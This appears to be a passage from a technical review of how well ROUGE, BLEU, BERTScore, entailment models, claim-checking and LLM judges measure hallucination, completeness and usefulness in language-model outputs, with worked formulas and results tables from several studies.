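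Overlap scores don't measure whether a claim is supported or true. One of Jing and colleagues' examples is the sentence "The total charge for the booking is 1,078.84 CAD". A false version changes the amount to 899.50, and another version keeps the correct amount but adds a twelve-word comparison with the price of a new iPhone. Compared with the original, the false version has a ROUGE-L F1 of 0.89 and the longer version has 0.60, counting each amount as one word. Inserting "not" in the tablet example also barely lowered the score. Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025) say in *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* that embeddings don't reliably solve this problem.

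Length causes the opposite error, as it did for the long answers when the reference was "Paris". If an answer of n words contains all k words of the reference in order, the formula for ROUGE-L F1 reduces to

$$F1 = \frac{2k}{n+k}$$

With a cut-off of 0.3, a correct answer passes only if it is at most 5.67 times as long as the reference. If the reference is one word, the answer can have at most five words, or three with a cut-off of 0.5.

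*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tests ROUGE as a way to label answers right or wrong, and gives examples of a right answer marked wrong and a wrong answer marked right. A twelve-word sentence that correctly dates *Pride and Prejudice* to 1813 has an F1 of 0.15 against the reference "1813", so it counts as a hallucination. The incorrect answer "23 episodes" has an F1 of 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes", so it counts as correct.

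### ROUGE as the answer key

In the study, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B answered general-knowledge questions from NQ-Open, TriviaQA and SQuAD. The team labelled each answer twice, once using ROUGE-L with a cut-off of 0.3 and once using GPT-4o-mini, which was given the reference answer and classified the model's answer as correct, incorrect or a refusal. Refusals counted as hallucinations.

Three people then checked 200 of Mistral's answers to NQ-Open. They agreed well with each other, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.80. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

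$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which two sets of labels agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0.

| Label | Precision | Recall | F1 | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L, cut-off 0.3 | 0.401 | 0.957 | 0.565 | 0.142 |
| GPT-4o-mini judge | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.832 | 0.723 |

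Precision is the share of flagged answers that people considered wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that the method flagged. The figures fit a sample of 70 wrong and 130 correct answers. Each method would have flagged 67 of the wrong answers, but ROUGE would also have flagged 100 of the correct ones, compared with 24 for the judge.

The figure of 0.401 probably understates ROUGE's usual precision, because the team deliberately picked answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed. They can't have disagreed on all 200, since both flagged at least 64 of the same wrong answers. When Mistral answered NQ-Open questions without seeing example answers, ROUGE flagged 92 percent of its answers and the judge flagged 61 percent. Measured against the judge's labels, ROUGE's precision on the full set could therefore have been as high as 0.66. The people who checked the answers were friends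 and acquaintances of the team, not specialists, though that matters less for trivia than for medicine.

### What wrong labels do to detectors

The team's main concern was the detectors that other researchers had tested with ROUGE labels. Detectors do not use the reference. Some estimate how uncertain the model was, for instance from how low a probability it assigned to its own words (perplexity) or how much the meaning varies when it answers ten times (semantic entropy). Others look for patterns in the model's internal activations.

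Detectors are usually judged by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a lower uncertainty score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. The table shows averages over the three question sets, without example answers in the prompt. The last two rows use only the length of the answers, so they are not real detectors.

| Detector | Llama, ROUGE labels | Llama, judge labels | Mistral, ROUGE labels | Mistral, judge labels |
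|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| EigenScore (activations) | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| eRank (activations) | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |
| Answer length | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.908 | 0.644 |
| Mean length of ten answers | 0.780 | 0.680 | 0.864 | 0.645 |

The largest fall for a published detector was for perplexity with Mistral on NQ-Open, from a good score of 0.852 to 0.584, which is only a little better than guessing. The abstract of *The Illusion of Progress* gives this fall as 45.9 percent, which is the difference divided by the new value. Dividing by the original value, as is more usual, gives 31 percent. The falls were generally smaller with Llama, and the scores for perplexity and semantic entropy rose slightly.

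Under ROUGE labels, answer length beat every detector for both models, as the formula for F1 would lead us to expect. If long answers nearly always fail the cut-off, a program can predict the label by counting words, without checking any facts. In another test, four repetitions of the sentences in Mistral's answers raised AUROC on NQ-Open from 0.852 to 0.964, although the answers contained no new claims.

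Answers that the judge labeled wrong tended to be longer, so length is somewhat useful for detecting them. When the prompt included five example answers, the mean length of ten answers had an AUROC of 0.713 for Mistral, higher than every detector except semantic entropy (0.732). For Llama, its AUROC was 0.721, below perplexity (0.784) and several other detectors.

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, explain why this kind of error is worse than random noise. Let A be a detector's true AUROC, a the share of answers labelled correct that really are correct, and b the share of answers labelled wrong that really are wrong. If the labelling errors have nothing to do with the detector's scores, the measured value is

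$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} = \tfrac{1}{2} + (a+b-1)\left(A-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

With a and b both at 0.9, a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.74. Random label errors pull every detector's measured AUROC towards 0.5 without favouring any of them. But if the labels and the detector both depend on length, the detector is scored as correct when it matches the labels' mistakes, and its measured AUROC can rise above the true one.

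Noise in the judge's labels can't plausibly explain the fall from 0.852 to 0.584. If ROUGE's errors were random, perplexity's true AUROC would be at least 0.852, and noise in the judge's labels could lower it to 0.584 only if a + b − 1 were at most 0.24. In the sample that people checked, a + b − 1 was 0.71.

Santilli and colleagues tested seven ways of labelling answers on four datasets, with four models and eight detectors. Answer length did about as well as proper detectors when the labels came from overlap or embedding metrics, but came last when they came from LLM judges. Four people each labelled the same 450 answers, and their labels agreed best with those of an LLM judge and AlignScore, an entailment-based metric. The labels from ROUGE-L F1 and sentence-embedding cosine similarity depended heavily on the cut-off, and the best cut-off varied with the task and with how wordy the model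 was.

### Choosing the cut-off with human labels

If the cut-off is the problem, a developer could choose it using human labels. Valjakka and colleagues tried this with 300 questions from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and TruthfulQA. Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B each answered every question, giving 900 answers. One person labelled all the answers for factual correctness, and a second person labelled 300 of them. Agreement between the two had a kappa of 0.81.

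For ROUGE-L and BERTScore, the researchers chose the cut-off on two thirds of each model's answers and tested it on the rest. They also tested an entailment model, which labelled an answer as a hallucination if the estimated probability that the reference supported it was below 50 percent. They gave each LLM judge two prompts, one about faithfulness to the reference and one about factual correctness. The kappas in the table are averages over the three answering models, and the counts are totals.

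| Label | Kappa with human labels | Correct answers flagged (of 499) | Hallucinations missed (of 401) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.40 | 63 | 195 |
| BERTScore | 0.40 | 146 | 123 |
| Entailment model | 0.04 | 468 | 6 |
| GPT-5-mini, faithfulness prompt | 0.41 | 255 | 15 |
| GPT-5-mini, correctness prompt | 0.72 | 58 | 66 |
| GPT-5.4, faithfulness prompt | 0.19 | 381 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4, correctness prompt | 0.72 | 76 | 47 |
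| Claude Opus 4.7, faithfulness prompt | 0.72 | 84 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, correctness prompt | 0.74 | 54 | 58 |

The best cut-offs for ROUGE-L were between 0.03 and 0.07, far below the 0.3 or 0.5 that other researchers had used. With cut-offs this low, a long correct answer can pass, but so can a wrong one that shares a word or two with the reference. ROUGE-L flagged only 13 percent of the correct answers as hallucinations but missed 49 percent of the actual hallucinations. BERTScore's two error rates were similar to each other, and it agreed with people no better overall.

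The entailment model flagged 94 percent of the correct answers, because a short reference rarely supports everything in a full sentence. GPT-5.4 behaved similarly when the prompt asked about faithfulness. In a separate test, removing the extra details from answers before judging them with the faithfulness prompt reduced the share of correct answers flagged from 52.9 to 23.2 percent.

Using a stronger model did not solve the problem. GPT-5.4 followed the faithfulness prompt more strictly than the smaller GPT-5-mini did, so it agreed less with the human labellers, who were using a different criterion. Llama 3 8B, one of the small open models, was too lenient with the correctness prompt and missed most hallucinations. A developer who uses an LLM judge to check facts against short references therefore has to tell it that a missing detail is not an error.

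### Four datasets and 37 models

In *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics: The Mirage of Hallucination Detection*, Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared six types of metric on four datasets. They used 37 language models from five families, with up to 70 billion parameters, and five decoding methods (ways of choosing each next word).

The 37 models wrote answers for TruthfulQA and FaithDial, a dataset of conversations based on a source text. Nobody labelled those answers for hallucination, so they provide no evidence about whether the metrics agree with people. The comparison with labels uses the other two datasets. Begin has human labels for replies by older models such as GPT-2 and T5, and HaluEval pairs correct responses with hallucinated ones written by ChatGPT.

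The paper doesn't report how well the overlap metrics, ROUGE-L and SacreBLEU, or ordinary BERTScore match people's judgments. It reports this for only one similarity metric, Knowledge-BERTScore, which compares the output with the source text instead of a reference answer. Its weighted F1, an average of the F1 for hallucinated and sound responses, was as follows.

| Knowledge-BERTScore | Begin, CMU-DoG | Begin, TopicalChat | Begin, Wizard of Wikipedia | HaluEval, dialogue | HaluEval, questions | Average |
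|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted F1 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.66 |

The three Begin figures don't show that Knowledge-BERTScore can detect hallucinations. At the cut-off that gave the highest F1, it labelled nearly every response in all three subsets a hallucination. More than 80 percent of the responses in the first two subsets were hallucinations, so a program that labelled every response a hallucination would get the same 0.75 and 0.74. The metric did clearly better than chance only on the HaluEval questions.

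The other kinds of metric had the following averages on the same measure.

| Other metric | How it works | Average weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | GPT-4o-mini classifies the response | 0.74 |
| Ensemble | Combines five of the metrics, including the judge | 0.73 |
| Critic | Entailment model trained on conversations | 0.67 |
| Q² | Asks questions about the output and answers them from the source | 0.57 |
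| UniEval consistency | Trained evaluator of factual consistency | 0.54 |

The judge, which the paper calls GPT-4, was the smaller GPT-4o-mini. It had the best average and the most consistent results, from 0.66 to 0.84. Critic scored 0.83 on Wizard of Wikipedia but only 0.49 and 0.53 on HaluEval, where the text was less like its training data. By contrast, Q² scored 0.87 on HaluEval questions but no more than 0.51 on Begin.

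Most pairs of metrics had weak or no rank correlation, so at most a few metrics could have been measuring hallucination well. One explanation is that the Gemma models often declined to answer, which lowered their Knowledge-BERTScore but got them good scores from Critic and the LLM judge.

### Entailment models

Entailment models have an advantage over similarity metrics when a complete source is available, because their training data includes sentence pairs that look alike but contradict each other.

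Jing and colleagues tested HHEM, an open model with 184 million parameters. It accepts only 512 tokens at a time, so they divided each source into overlapping segments, compared the output with every segment, and kept the highest score. For one test, they took 51 five-sentence summaries of customer-service conversations and had GPT-4o alter the sentences by changing or adding a fact. Scores ran from 1 (highly unfaithful) to 5 (highly faithful).

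| Checker | Original summaries | A fact changed in every sentence | A fact added to every sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM | 4.25 | 1.55 | 3.27 |
| HHEM with extra training on added facts | 4.16 | 1.15 | 1.08 |
| GPT-4 with a scoring guide | 4.90 | 1.06 | 1.29 |

HHEM caught changed facts almost as well as GPT-4 but often missed added information. Extra training fixed this on these summaries, although Jing and colleagues found that slightly too much training made HHEM also reject creative wording. HHEM took 0.007 seconds per summary, while GPT-4 took 6.8 seconds when it explained its scores. The test used artificial errors, so it measures how the checkers respond to known mistakes, not how well they agree with experts about natural ones.

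Malin and colleagues list 12 comparisons of metrics with human judgment on summaries and similar texts, published from 2019 to 2023. All 12 included n-gram overlap, which never ranked first. Language models, which in this review include trained entailment models, ranked first five times, methods that generate questions and compare the answers four times, graph-based methods twice, and embeddings once. Most of these studies are old, and the models that wrote the summaries were much weaker than today's.

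### Checking claims one by one

A long answer can contain nine true claims and one false one, and the error may not show up in a single score for the whole text. The factual correctness measure in RAGAS, a widely used evaluation toolkit, works in three steps.

1. A language model splits both the output and the reference into short, separate claims.
2. A model checks whether the reference supports each claim in the output, and whether the output supports each claim in the reference.
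3. The share of the output's claims that the reference supports is the precision, the share of the reference's claims that the output supports is the recall, and the final score is their F1.

The result is similar to ROUGE but compares claims instead of words. Changing one number makes an entire claim fail, but rewording a claim should not affect the score. Developers can also use the list of failed claims to find the error.

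In *Can We Trust the Judges?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) tested whether such scores fall steadily as errors accumulate. They took 100 questions with paragraph-length answers from Google's Natural Questions and produced five versions of each answer. The first paraphrased the original, and each later version contained more false details. They correlated the scores with the level of corruption, so a perfect method would have a Kendall tau of −1.

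Six open models acting as judges, with the reference in the prompt, had taus from −0.70 to −0.86. RAGAS with GPT-4o-mini reached −0.95. In a cheaper version, an open model split the text into claims and a small entailment model checked them. This version reached −0.94 with one open model and −0.96 with another. Llama 3.3 70B was used in both set-ups and reached −0.86 as a judge and −0.94 when it only split the text, so the gain came at least partly from the method.

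The test suits claim-by-claim checking unusually well because the corruption changes a few facts at a time. It also didn't include a leading model as a judge. Two people compared the artificial errors with an expert's errors on 20 questions and usually found them equally suitable. But nobody rated how serious the errors were, so a wrong date and a wrong dose would each count as one claim.

Gharsallah and colleagues didn't test ROUGE or BERTScore, but they describe two older studies that did. In GO FIGURE (2021), ROUGE scores sometimes rose when researchers added more errors to the summaries. TRUE (2022), which combined 11 human-labelled datasets, found that entailment and question-based methods identified individual errors much better than BERTScore and n-gram overlap did.

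After an answer is split into claims, each claim still has to be checked against a source. If the reference is "1813", the answer "1813, by Jane Austen" contains one supported claim and one unsupported claim, so its precision is 0.5. Checking whether the second claim is true requires another source. Gharsallah and colleagues also note that adding empty phrases such as "the document discusses" can raise scores from AlignScore and from MiniCheck, a small fact-checking model.

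### When the right answer is a name or a date

Overlap metrics work best on questions with one short answer. Malin and colleagues consider exact matching useful for yes-or-no questions and single-name answers. Lexical matching, a more lenient method, counts any output that contains the reference answer as correct. In one 2023 study in their review, lexical matching and an LLM judge were the best methods on both Natural Questions and TriviaQA, ahead of embeddings.

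Santilli and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. ROUGE-L recall with a cut-off of 1, which accepts an answer only if it contains every word of the reference in order, matched human judgements better than any other overlap or embedding label they tested. Only the LLM judge and AlignScore did better. Unlike F1, recall doesn't penalise a correct answer for its length.

*The Illusion of Progress* also tested how well several metrics separated the answers that GPT-4o-mini marked correct from those it marked wrong, this time without a cut-off. ROUGE did better than the paper's title suggests. The table gives the AUROC for each metric, averaged over the three question sets.

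| Metric | Llama, no examples | Llama, five examples | Mistral, no examples | Mistral, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 0.878 | 0.921 | 0.825 | 0.878 |
| BERTScore | 0.769 | 0.848 | 0.730 | 0.770 |
| BLEU | 0.624 | 0.536 | 0.682 | 0.627 |
| SummaC (entailment) | 0.782 | 0.776 | 0.778 | 0.795 |
| UniEval (trained evaluator) | 0.830 | 0.933 | 0.706 | 0.801 |

ROUGE did best in three of the four columns and came a close second in the other. BLEU did badly, as expected with such short references. ROUGE improved when the prompt contained five examples of short answers, such as "Paris". With these examples, ROUGE counted 28.1 percent of Llama's answers on NQ-Open as correct and the judge counted 29.2 percent. Without them, the figures were 24.2 and 43.2 percent. Part of the improvement may have come from refusals, which rose from 139 to 692 of the 3,610 answers and are easy for both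 methods to mark as not matching the reference.

These labels came from a judge that saw the reference answer, so they probably favour similarity metrics more than Valjakka and colleagues' human labels do. Under those human labels, an answer was a hallucination even if the main answer was right and only a detail was wrong. Lexical matching can't find such an error because it accepts any answer that contains the reference. If the reference is "1813", it would accept both "1813, by Emily Brontë" and "1813 or 1847".

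## Do they register completeness and usefulness?

An output can contain nothing false and still leave out what the reader needs. Recall, the share of the reference's words that appear in the output, should register such omissions because each missing word lowers it. ROUGE recall would come close to measuring completeness if the reference contained exactly the points a good answer needs, each with a word count proportional to its importance.

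Real references don't divide their words that way, so an incomplete answer can have higher recall than a complete one. The tablet reference, "The patient should take the tablet with food", has eight words. "The patient should take the tablet" contains six of them, so its ROUGE-1 recall is 0.75 even without the advice about food. "Take the tablet with food" includes everything the patient needs but has only five of the reference's words, for a recall of 0.63.

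The reference may also include points the question didn't ask about. *Beyond BLEU* (Nainia, Vignes-Lebbe and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a system that answers questions about plant descriptions. Asked what the base of the leaves was like, the model answered that it was wedge-shaped. The reference also described the tip of the leaf, which the question hadn't mentioned. In English translation, the answer contains 7 of the reference's 24 words, a recall of 0.29, but a biodiversity expert gave it 5 out of 5 for completeness.

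The other question asked which organs a description mentioned. The model's answer left out the peduncle (the flower stalk), and the expert gave it a 4. The answer also listed flowers and petals, which were in the description but missing from the reference. Including them does not raise recall, and it lowers precision. Even so, this answer had a ROUGE-L of 0.80, while the complete answer about the leaf base had 0.47.

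### What counts as complete

Raters can judge completeness against the reference, the source or the reader's needs. In *The current status of large language models in summarizing radiology report impressions* (2024), three clinical experts rated how fully each generated impression (the conclusion of a radiology report) covered the reference impression. Nainia and colleagues asked their expert whether the answer included all the relevant information from the plant description. In *Development of a Human Evaluation Framework and Correlation with Automated Metrics* (2024), Croxford, Gao and colleagues counted a diagnosis as omitted if clinicians would have considered it and the model hadn't listed it.

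Similarity metrics should predict ratings best when raters use the reference as a checklist. The raters in *RAGCHECKER* (Ru, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) came close to doing this, because they saw critiques in which GPT-4 compared each answer with the reference. ROUGE-L's correlation with completeness was highest in that study and lowest in the diagnosis study.

| Study | What raters used | Sample | ROUGE-L, Pearson r with completeness |
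|---|---|---|---|
| Ru and colleagues | Critiques based on the reference | 280 pairs of answers | 0.48 |
| Nainia and colleagues | The source description | 100 answers | 0.26 |
| Croxford and colleagues | Clinical judgment | 186 lists of diagnoses | 0.14 |

The studies also differ in subject, model and design, so the order is only suggestive. None of them tested chrF, which might do well because it gives extra weight to recall.

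### Completeness compared with correctness

Ru and colleagues used eight systems that retrieve documents and then answer questions about them, on ten subjects including biomedicine, finance and novels. They compared 280 pairs of answers, each pair from two systems answering the same question, so a metric couldn't do well by tracking how hard the questions were. Two raters judged which answer was better and by how much, on a scale from −2 to 2, separately for correctness, completeness and overall quality. The researchers then correlated these preferences with the difference between the two answers' metric scores.

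| Metric | Correctness | Completeness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| BERTScore | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| RAGChecker (compares claims) | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Correlation between the two raters | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

ROUGE-L's Pearson correlation with completeness was 0.16 higher than its correlation with correctness, and with 280 pairs a gap that large is unlikely to be chance. Raters agreed more about completeness, but this explains little of the gap. A single rater's preferences would have a reliability of 0.72 for completeness and 0.64 for correctness, which limits a metric's correlation to 0.85 and 0.80 respectively. ROUGE-L reached 56 percent of the limit for completeness and 40 percent of the limit for correctness. BLEU, which has no recall term, correlated slightly better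 with correctness than with completeness, but that difference is small enough to be chance.

Embedding similarity did surprisingly well against RAGChecker, which compares claims much as RAGAS does. Ru and colleagues write that RAGChecker had the strongest correlation for all three qualities, but in their Spearman correlations embedding similarity was slightly ahead on completeness, 0.61 to 0.58.

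The raters were seven in-house annotators and three graduate students, and the paper mentions no expertise in the ten subjects, so these are not expert ratings in the usual sense. They were instructed to refer to the GPT-4 critiques, so an answer that missed something in the reference would probably have looked incomplete to them even if the missing point was unimportant. GPT-4 also wrote the references for most of the subjects, by expanding short human answers, and generated the answers for two of the eight systems.

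Popp, Keck and colleagues also found a good result for embedding similarity in *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?* Twenty participants judged eight answers to a question about audio listening tests, using one of four rating methods. Completeness was one of four parts of what the study called honesty. For every method, the participants' ranking on honesty correlated significantly with the answers' cosine similarity to a reference.

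However, Popp and colleagues had chosen the answers partly by cosine similarity. For each of four models, they picked a good answer by reading the outputs and a bad one by its low similarity score. Suppose the metric and the participants both ranked the four good answers above the four bad ones, but ordered the answers within each group at random. Of the 28 possible pairs, they would agree on the 16 that contain one good and one bad answer, and on about half of the other 12. The expected Kendall tau, which is agreements minus disagreements divided by the number of pairs, would be (22 − 6)/28, or 0.57, which Popp and colleagues would call strong. The selection alone could therefore have produced much of the result.

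### Longer answers

BLEU's relation to completeness may depend on whether outputs are shorter or longer than the reference. In Van Veen and colleagues' 2023 preprint *Clinical Text Summarization*, BLEU correlated more strongly than the other tested metrics with physicians' preferences for completeness. BERTScore and MEDCON, which compares medical concepts, correlated most strongly with their preferences for correctness. The preprint suggests that BLEU correlates with completeness because longer summaries have more text that can match the reference and get a smaller brevity penalty.

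Suppose a reference has 40 words and a summary has 30. The brevity penalty multiplies BLEU by $e^{1-40/30}$, or 0.72. If the summary grows to 40 words and its n-gram precision stays the same, BLEU rises by 40 percent. Beyond 40 words there is no penalty, so further information raises BLEU only if its wording matches the reference well enough to raise precision. Greater completeness can therefore raise BLEU among short summaries and lower it among long chatbot answers. This might explain why BLEU did best on completeness in the clinical study and worst of the four similarity metrics in RAGChecker's.

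Short references also lower the F1 scores of complete answers, as they did when the reference was "Paris". *CRISS* (2026) reports the same problem with a chatbot for cancer registry staff. In one of Nainia and colleagues' examples, the question asked about the colour of the hairs under a plant's leaflets, and the reference was "The hairs are white." The model gave the right colour and added that the hairs were dense and semi-erect. An expert rated the answer 5 for completeness, but its ROUGE-L was 0.22 and its BLEU was 1.7 out of 100.

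A metric can correlate negatively with completeness. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026) compared situation reports that language models wrote about three disasters with reports written by people. A language model, not an expert, scored completeness. For Cyclone Idai, BERTScore correlated with completeness at −0.43. Longer reports were more complete (r = 0.53) and had lower BERTScores (r = −0.45), so some negative correlation was to be expected.

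A *partial correlation* estimates what is left after allowing for length. If x is BERTScore, y is completeness and z is length, then

$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

The correlation here is about −0.25. Length explains much of the negative correlation but not all of it, and the paper suggests that BERTScore penalises some of the added detail that makes a report complete. ROUGE-L did not correlate significantly with completeness for any of the three disasters.

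### Plant descriptions

Nainia and colleagues tested a French-language system based on Llama 2 and Llama 3 and further trained on 16,962 questions and answers about plants. One biodiversity expert rated 100 of its answers from 1 to 5 on accuracy, completeness, relevance, fluency and use of botanical terms.

| Metric | Accuracy | Completeness | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.22 | not significant | 0.26 |
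| ROUGE-L | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| BERTScore | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.42 |

These Pearson correlations don't show the advantage for completeness that ROUGE-L had in RAGChecker's study. The 95 percent interval around BERTScore's correlation of 0.30 runs from about 0.11 to 0.47, so the study doesn't show whether the metrics track completeness better or worse than accuracy. The metrics did best on relevance, perhaps because an answer that strays from the question also differs more from a short reference. They barely tracked terminology, with correlations of 0.11 or less, and reached at most 0.20 for fluency.

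The expert's average rating for completeness was 4.53, so there were probably few seriously incomplete answers for a metric to detect. With only one rater, it's impossible to estimate how much of the variation in ratings was noise. Completeness and accuracy ratings correlated at 0.52, so a metric that tracked only one of them could still correlate with the other.

Nainia and colleagues conclude that similarity metrics can give high scores to answers with critical errors or omissions. The correlations they report are weak enough for this to happen, but their printed examples mostly show good answers getting low scores. All three example answers received a 5 for accuracy and at least a 4 for completeness, yet two had low BLEU and ROUGE-L scores.

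### Missing diagnoses

Croxford and colleagues found weak correlations between metrics and ratings even though 159 of the 186 lists they studied had omissions, so a lack of incomplete outputs is less likely to explain the result. GPT-3.5 wrote each list of likely diagnoses after reading parts of a hospital progress note, and the diagnoses in the note's treatment plan served as the reference. Two senior physicians and two other medical professionals refined their ratings until their agreement reached a kappa of at least 0.70.

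Of the ten metrics tested, ROUGE-L had the highest correlation with the omission ratings, but its Spearman's rho was only 0.11 and its Pearson r 0.14 (95 percent interval roughly 0 to 0.28). The other nine included versions of BERTScore built on medical text and learned metrics such as COMET, and none differed significantly from ROUGE-L on omissions.

Medical vocabulary is one likely reason. If the reference lists "myocardial infarction" and the model writes "heart attack", ROUGE-L gives no credit for the match, though a physician would recognize the same diagnosis. SapBERT Score, a version of BERTScore that uses a network trained on a large database of medical terms, should handle such synonyms better. Its correlation with plausibility, which covered hallucinated and potentially harmful diagnoses, was the highest of the metrics but still only 0.22.

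The task may also have made omissions hard to predict from the reference. The prompt asked for the top three direct and indirect diagnoses, and the model gave about four per note. For a patient with eight active problems, the model would almost certainly omit some, however well it chose. The physicians could also count a diagnosis as missing when the treatment plan didn't mention it, and comparing the output with that plan couldn't reveal such an omission.

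### Usefulness

Usefulness depends on who is asking, but a reference-based metric has no information about the reader beyond what the reference reflects. One question in the data for a personnel chatbot at the software company SAP is how to apply for half a day of holiday. According to the reference answer, employees in the asker's country can take only full days. A perfect copy of that answer would mislead an employee in a country that allows half days.

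Afzal, Kowsik and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing and Evaluating a Retrieval Augmented QA Chatbot using LLMs*, compared three models for this chatbot. They trained LongT5, a small model, on about 86,000 examples from the company. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had no such training and worked from a prompt and a retrieved article. One personnel expert rated a sample of 100 from 1 to 5 on readability, relevance, truthfulness and usability.

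| Measure | LongT5 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usability, expert's average | 2.59 | 3.32 | 4.11 |
| Truthfulness, expert's average | 3.67 | 4.09 | 4.41 |
| BLEU, average | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| ROUGE-L, average | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| BERTScore recall, average | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| BLEU, rho with expert | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| ROUGE-L, rho with expert | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| BERTScore F1, rho with expert | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

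LongT5 had by far the highest BLEU score, but the expert rated it last on all four qualities. It had learned the phrasing of the company's reference answers, which raises BLEU without making an answer more usable. ChatGPT recovered the most of the reference answers, as measured by BERTScore recall, but the expert didn't rate it first for usability.

The last three rows compare scores within each model, and the correlations are weakest for GPT-4, the model a company would be most likely to choose. Its answers may have varied less in quality, which would lower any metric's correlation. G-Eval's correlation for truthfulness was also lower for GPT-4 (0.45) than for LongT5 (0.73), but the drop was proportionally larger for BLEU and ROUGE-L. BERTScore recall had a rho of −0.02 for GPT-4, so it did not help identify that model's better answers.

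Afzal and colleagues don't specify which of the expert's four ratings they compared with the similarity metrics, so the correlations may refer to usability, another quality or some combination. For LLM judges, they report correlations by rating. Prometheus, a language model trained to grade text, had correlations for usability of 0.72 for LongT5, 0.39 for ChatGPT and 0.52 for GPT-4. They call these judges reference-free, but the judges' prompts printed in the paper include a reference answer.

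There is very little evidence on usefulness. The executives in EuroExec graded how practical each plan was, but the study reports correlations only with the average of all five grades. None of the studies described here compared BLEU, ROUGE, chrF and cosine similarity with separate expert ratings of hallucination, completeness and usefulness for the same outputs.

*Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations* (2026) is more favourable to similarity metrics. Language models wrote policy recommendations from reports, and ROUGE-L and BERTScore tended to agree with human annotators better than judges based on Llama and Cohere models did. But average human ratings ranged only from about 2.5 to 2.8 out of 3. With so little variation to predict, doing better than two LLM judges is weak evidence for the metrics. The paper also suggests that models may be better suited to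 offering a different perspective than to matching an expert's text. If so, the most useful recommendation could be one that the reference doesn't contain.

LLM judges, too, may agree with human raters less on usefulness than on some other qualities. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), eight students with an average of 35 months' experience tutoring mathematics rated tutoring responses. An LLM's scores correlated with theirs at a rho of 0.54 for usefulness, 0.71 for overall quality and 0.79 for how caring the response seemed.

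A metric that tracked accuracy perfectly would still miss much of what makes a text useful. *Using LLM-Generated Draft Replies to Support Human Experts* (2024) surveyed case handlers in the maritime industry who used language models to draft replies to inquiries. Their ratings of the drafts' accuracy correlated at 0.55 with their ratings of the accompanying summary's usefulness, so each accounts for about 30 percent of the variance in the other.

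The survey gives little support for instead measuring usefulness by how much a company's staff change a draft before sending it, which amounts to a similarity metric with the final reply as the reference. Case handlers' reports of how much they modified the drafts had almost no correlation with whether they found the summary useful (0.12) or felt more productive (0.02).

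## Can they rank systems correctly?

Developers often use a metric to choose between systems rather than to grade single answers. This only requires the systems' average scores to be in the right order, which is possible even if many individual scores are wrong.

### Random and systematic error

Suppose that system X really is better than system Y, and that its answers score 0.02 higher on average. The difference on a single question varies a lot, with a standard deviation of 0.10, because sometimes X's answer happens to share the reference's wording and sometimes Y's does. If the questions are independent, the average difference over n questions has a standard deviation of 0.10/√n. The probability that X comes out ahead is then

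$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{0.02\sqrt{n}}{0.10}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. On one question X scores higher only 58 percent of the time. With 25 questions the standard deviation falls to 0.02 and X wins 84 percent of the time. With 400 it falls to 0.005, and X almost always wins.

Now suppose Y's answers resemble the references in style, perhaps because they are about the same length, and this adds 0.03 to Y's average score. X, which led by 0.02, now trails by 0.01.

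| Questions | X ahead, random error only | X ahead, Y's style adds 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 46% |
| 25 | 84% | 31% |
| 100 | 98% | 16% |
| 400 | over 99.9% | 2% |

A larger test set averages out random errors but not Y's advantage on the metric, so adding questions only makes the wrong ranking more certain. With enough questions, Y's lead will be statistically significant even though the ranking is wrong.

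Two models' answers seem to have outscored better ones in this way. One was LongT5, the small model trained on SAP's own personnel answers, and the other was GPT-4o in Yim and colleagues' Chinese wound-care data.

### How much of the error is systematic?

*The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* estimates the size of each kind of error for older systems. It resamples the outputs and human ratings for pairs of systems thousands of times to see how often a metric and the raters disagree about which system is better. It then separates out the *bias*, the share of pairs that the metric would still order wrongly with unlimited outputs and ratings.

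| Texts | Metric | Pairs ordered wrongly | Still wrong with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries, expert ratings (136 pairs) | ROUGE-4 | 29.6% | 29.4% |
| | METEOR | 29.6% | 28.7% |
| | BERTScore | 33.0% | 33.8% |
| Translations into English, 2016–2019 (1,324 pairs) | BERTScore | 10.2% | 8.6% |
| | chrF | 12.4% | 10.5% |
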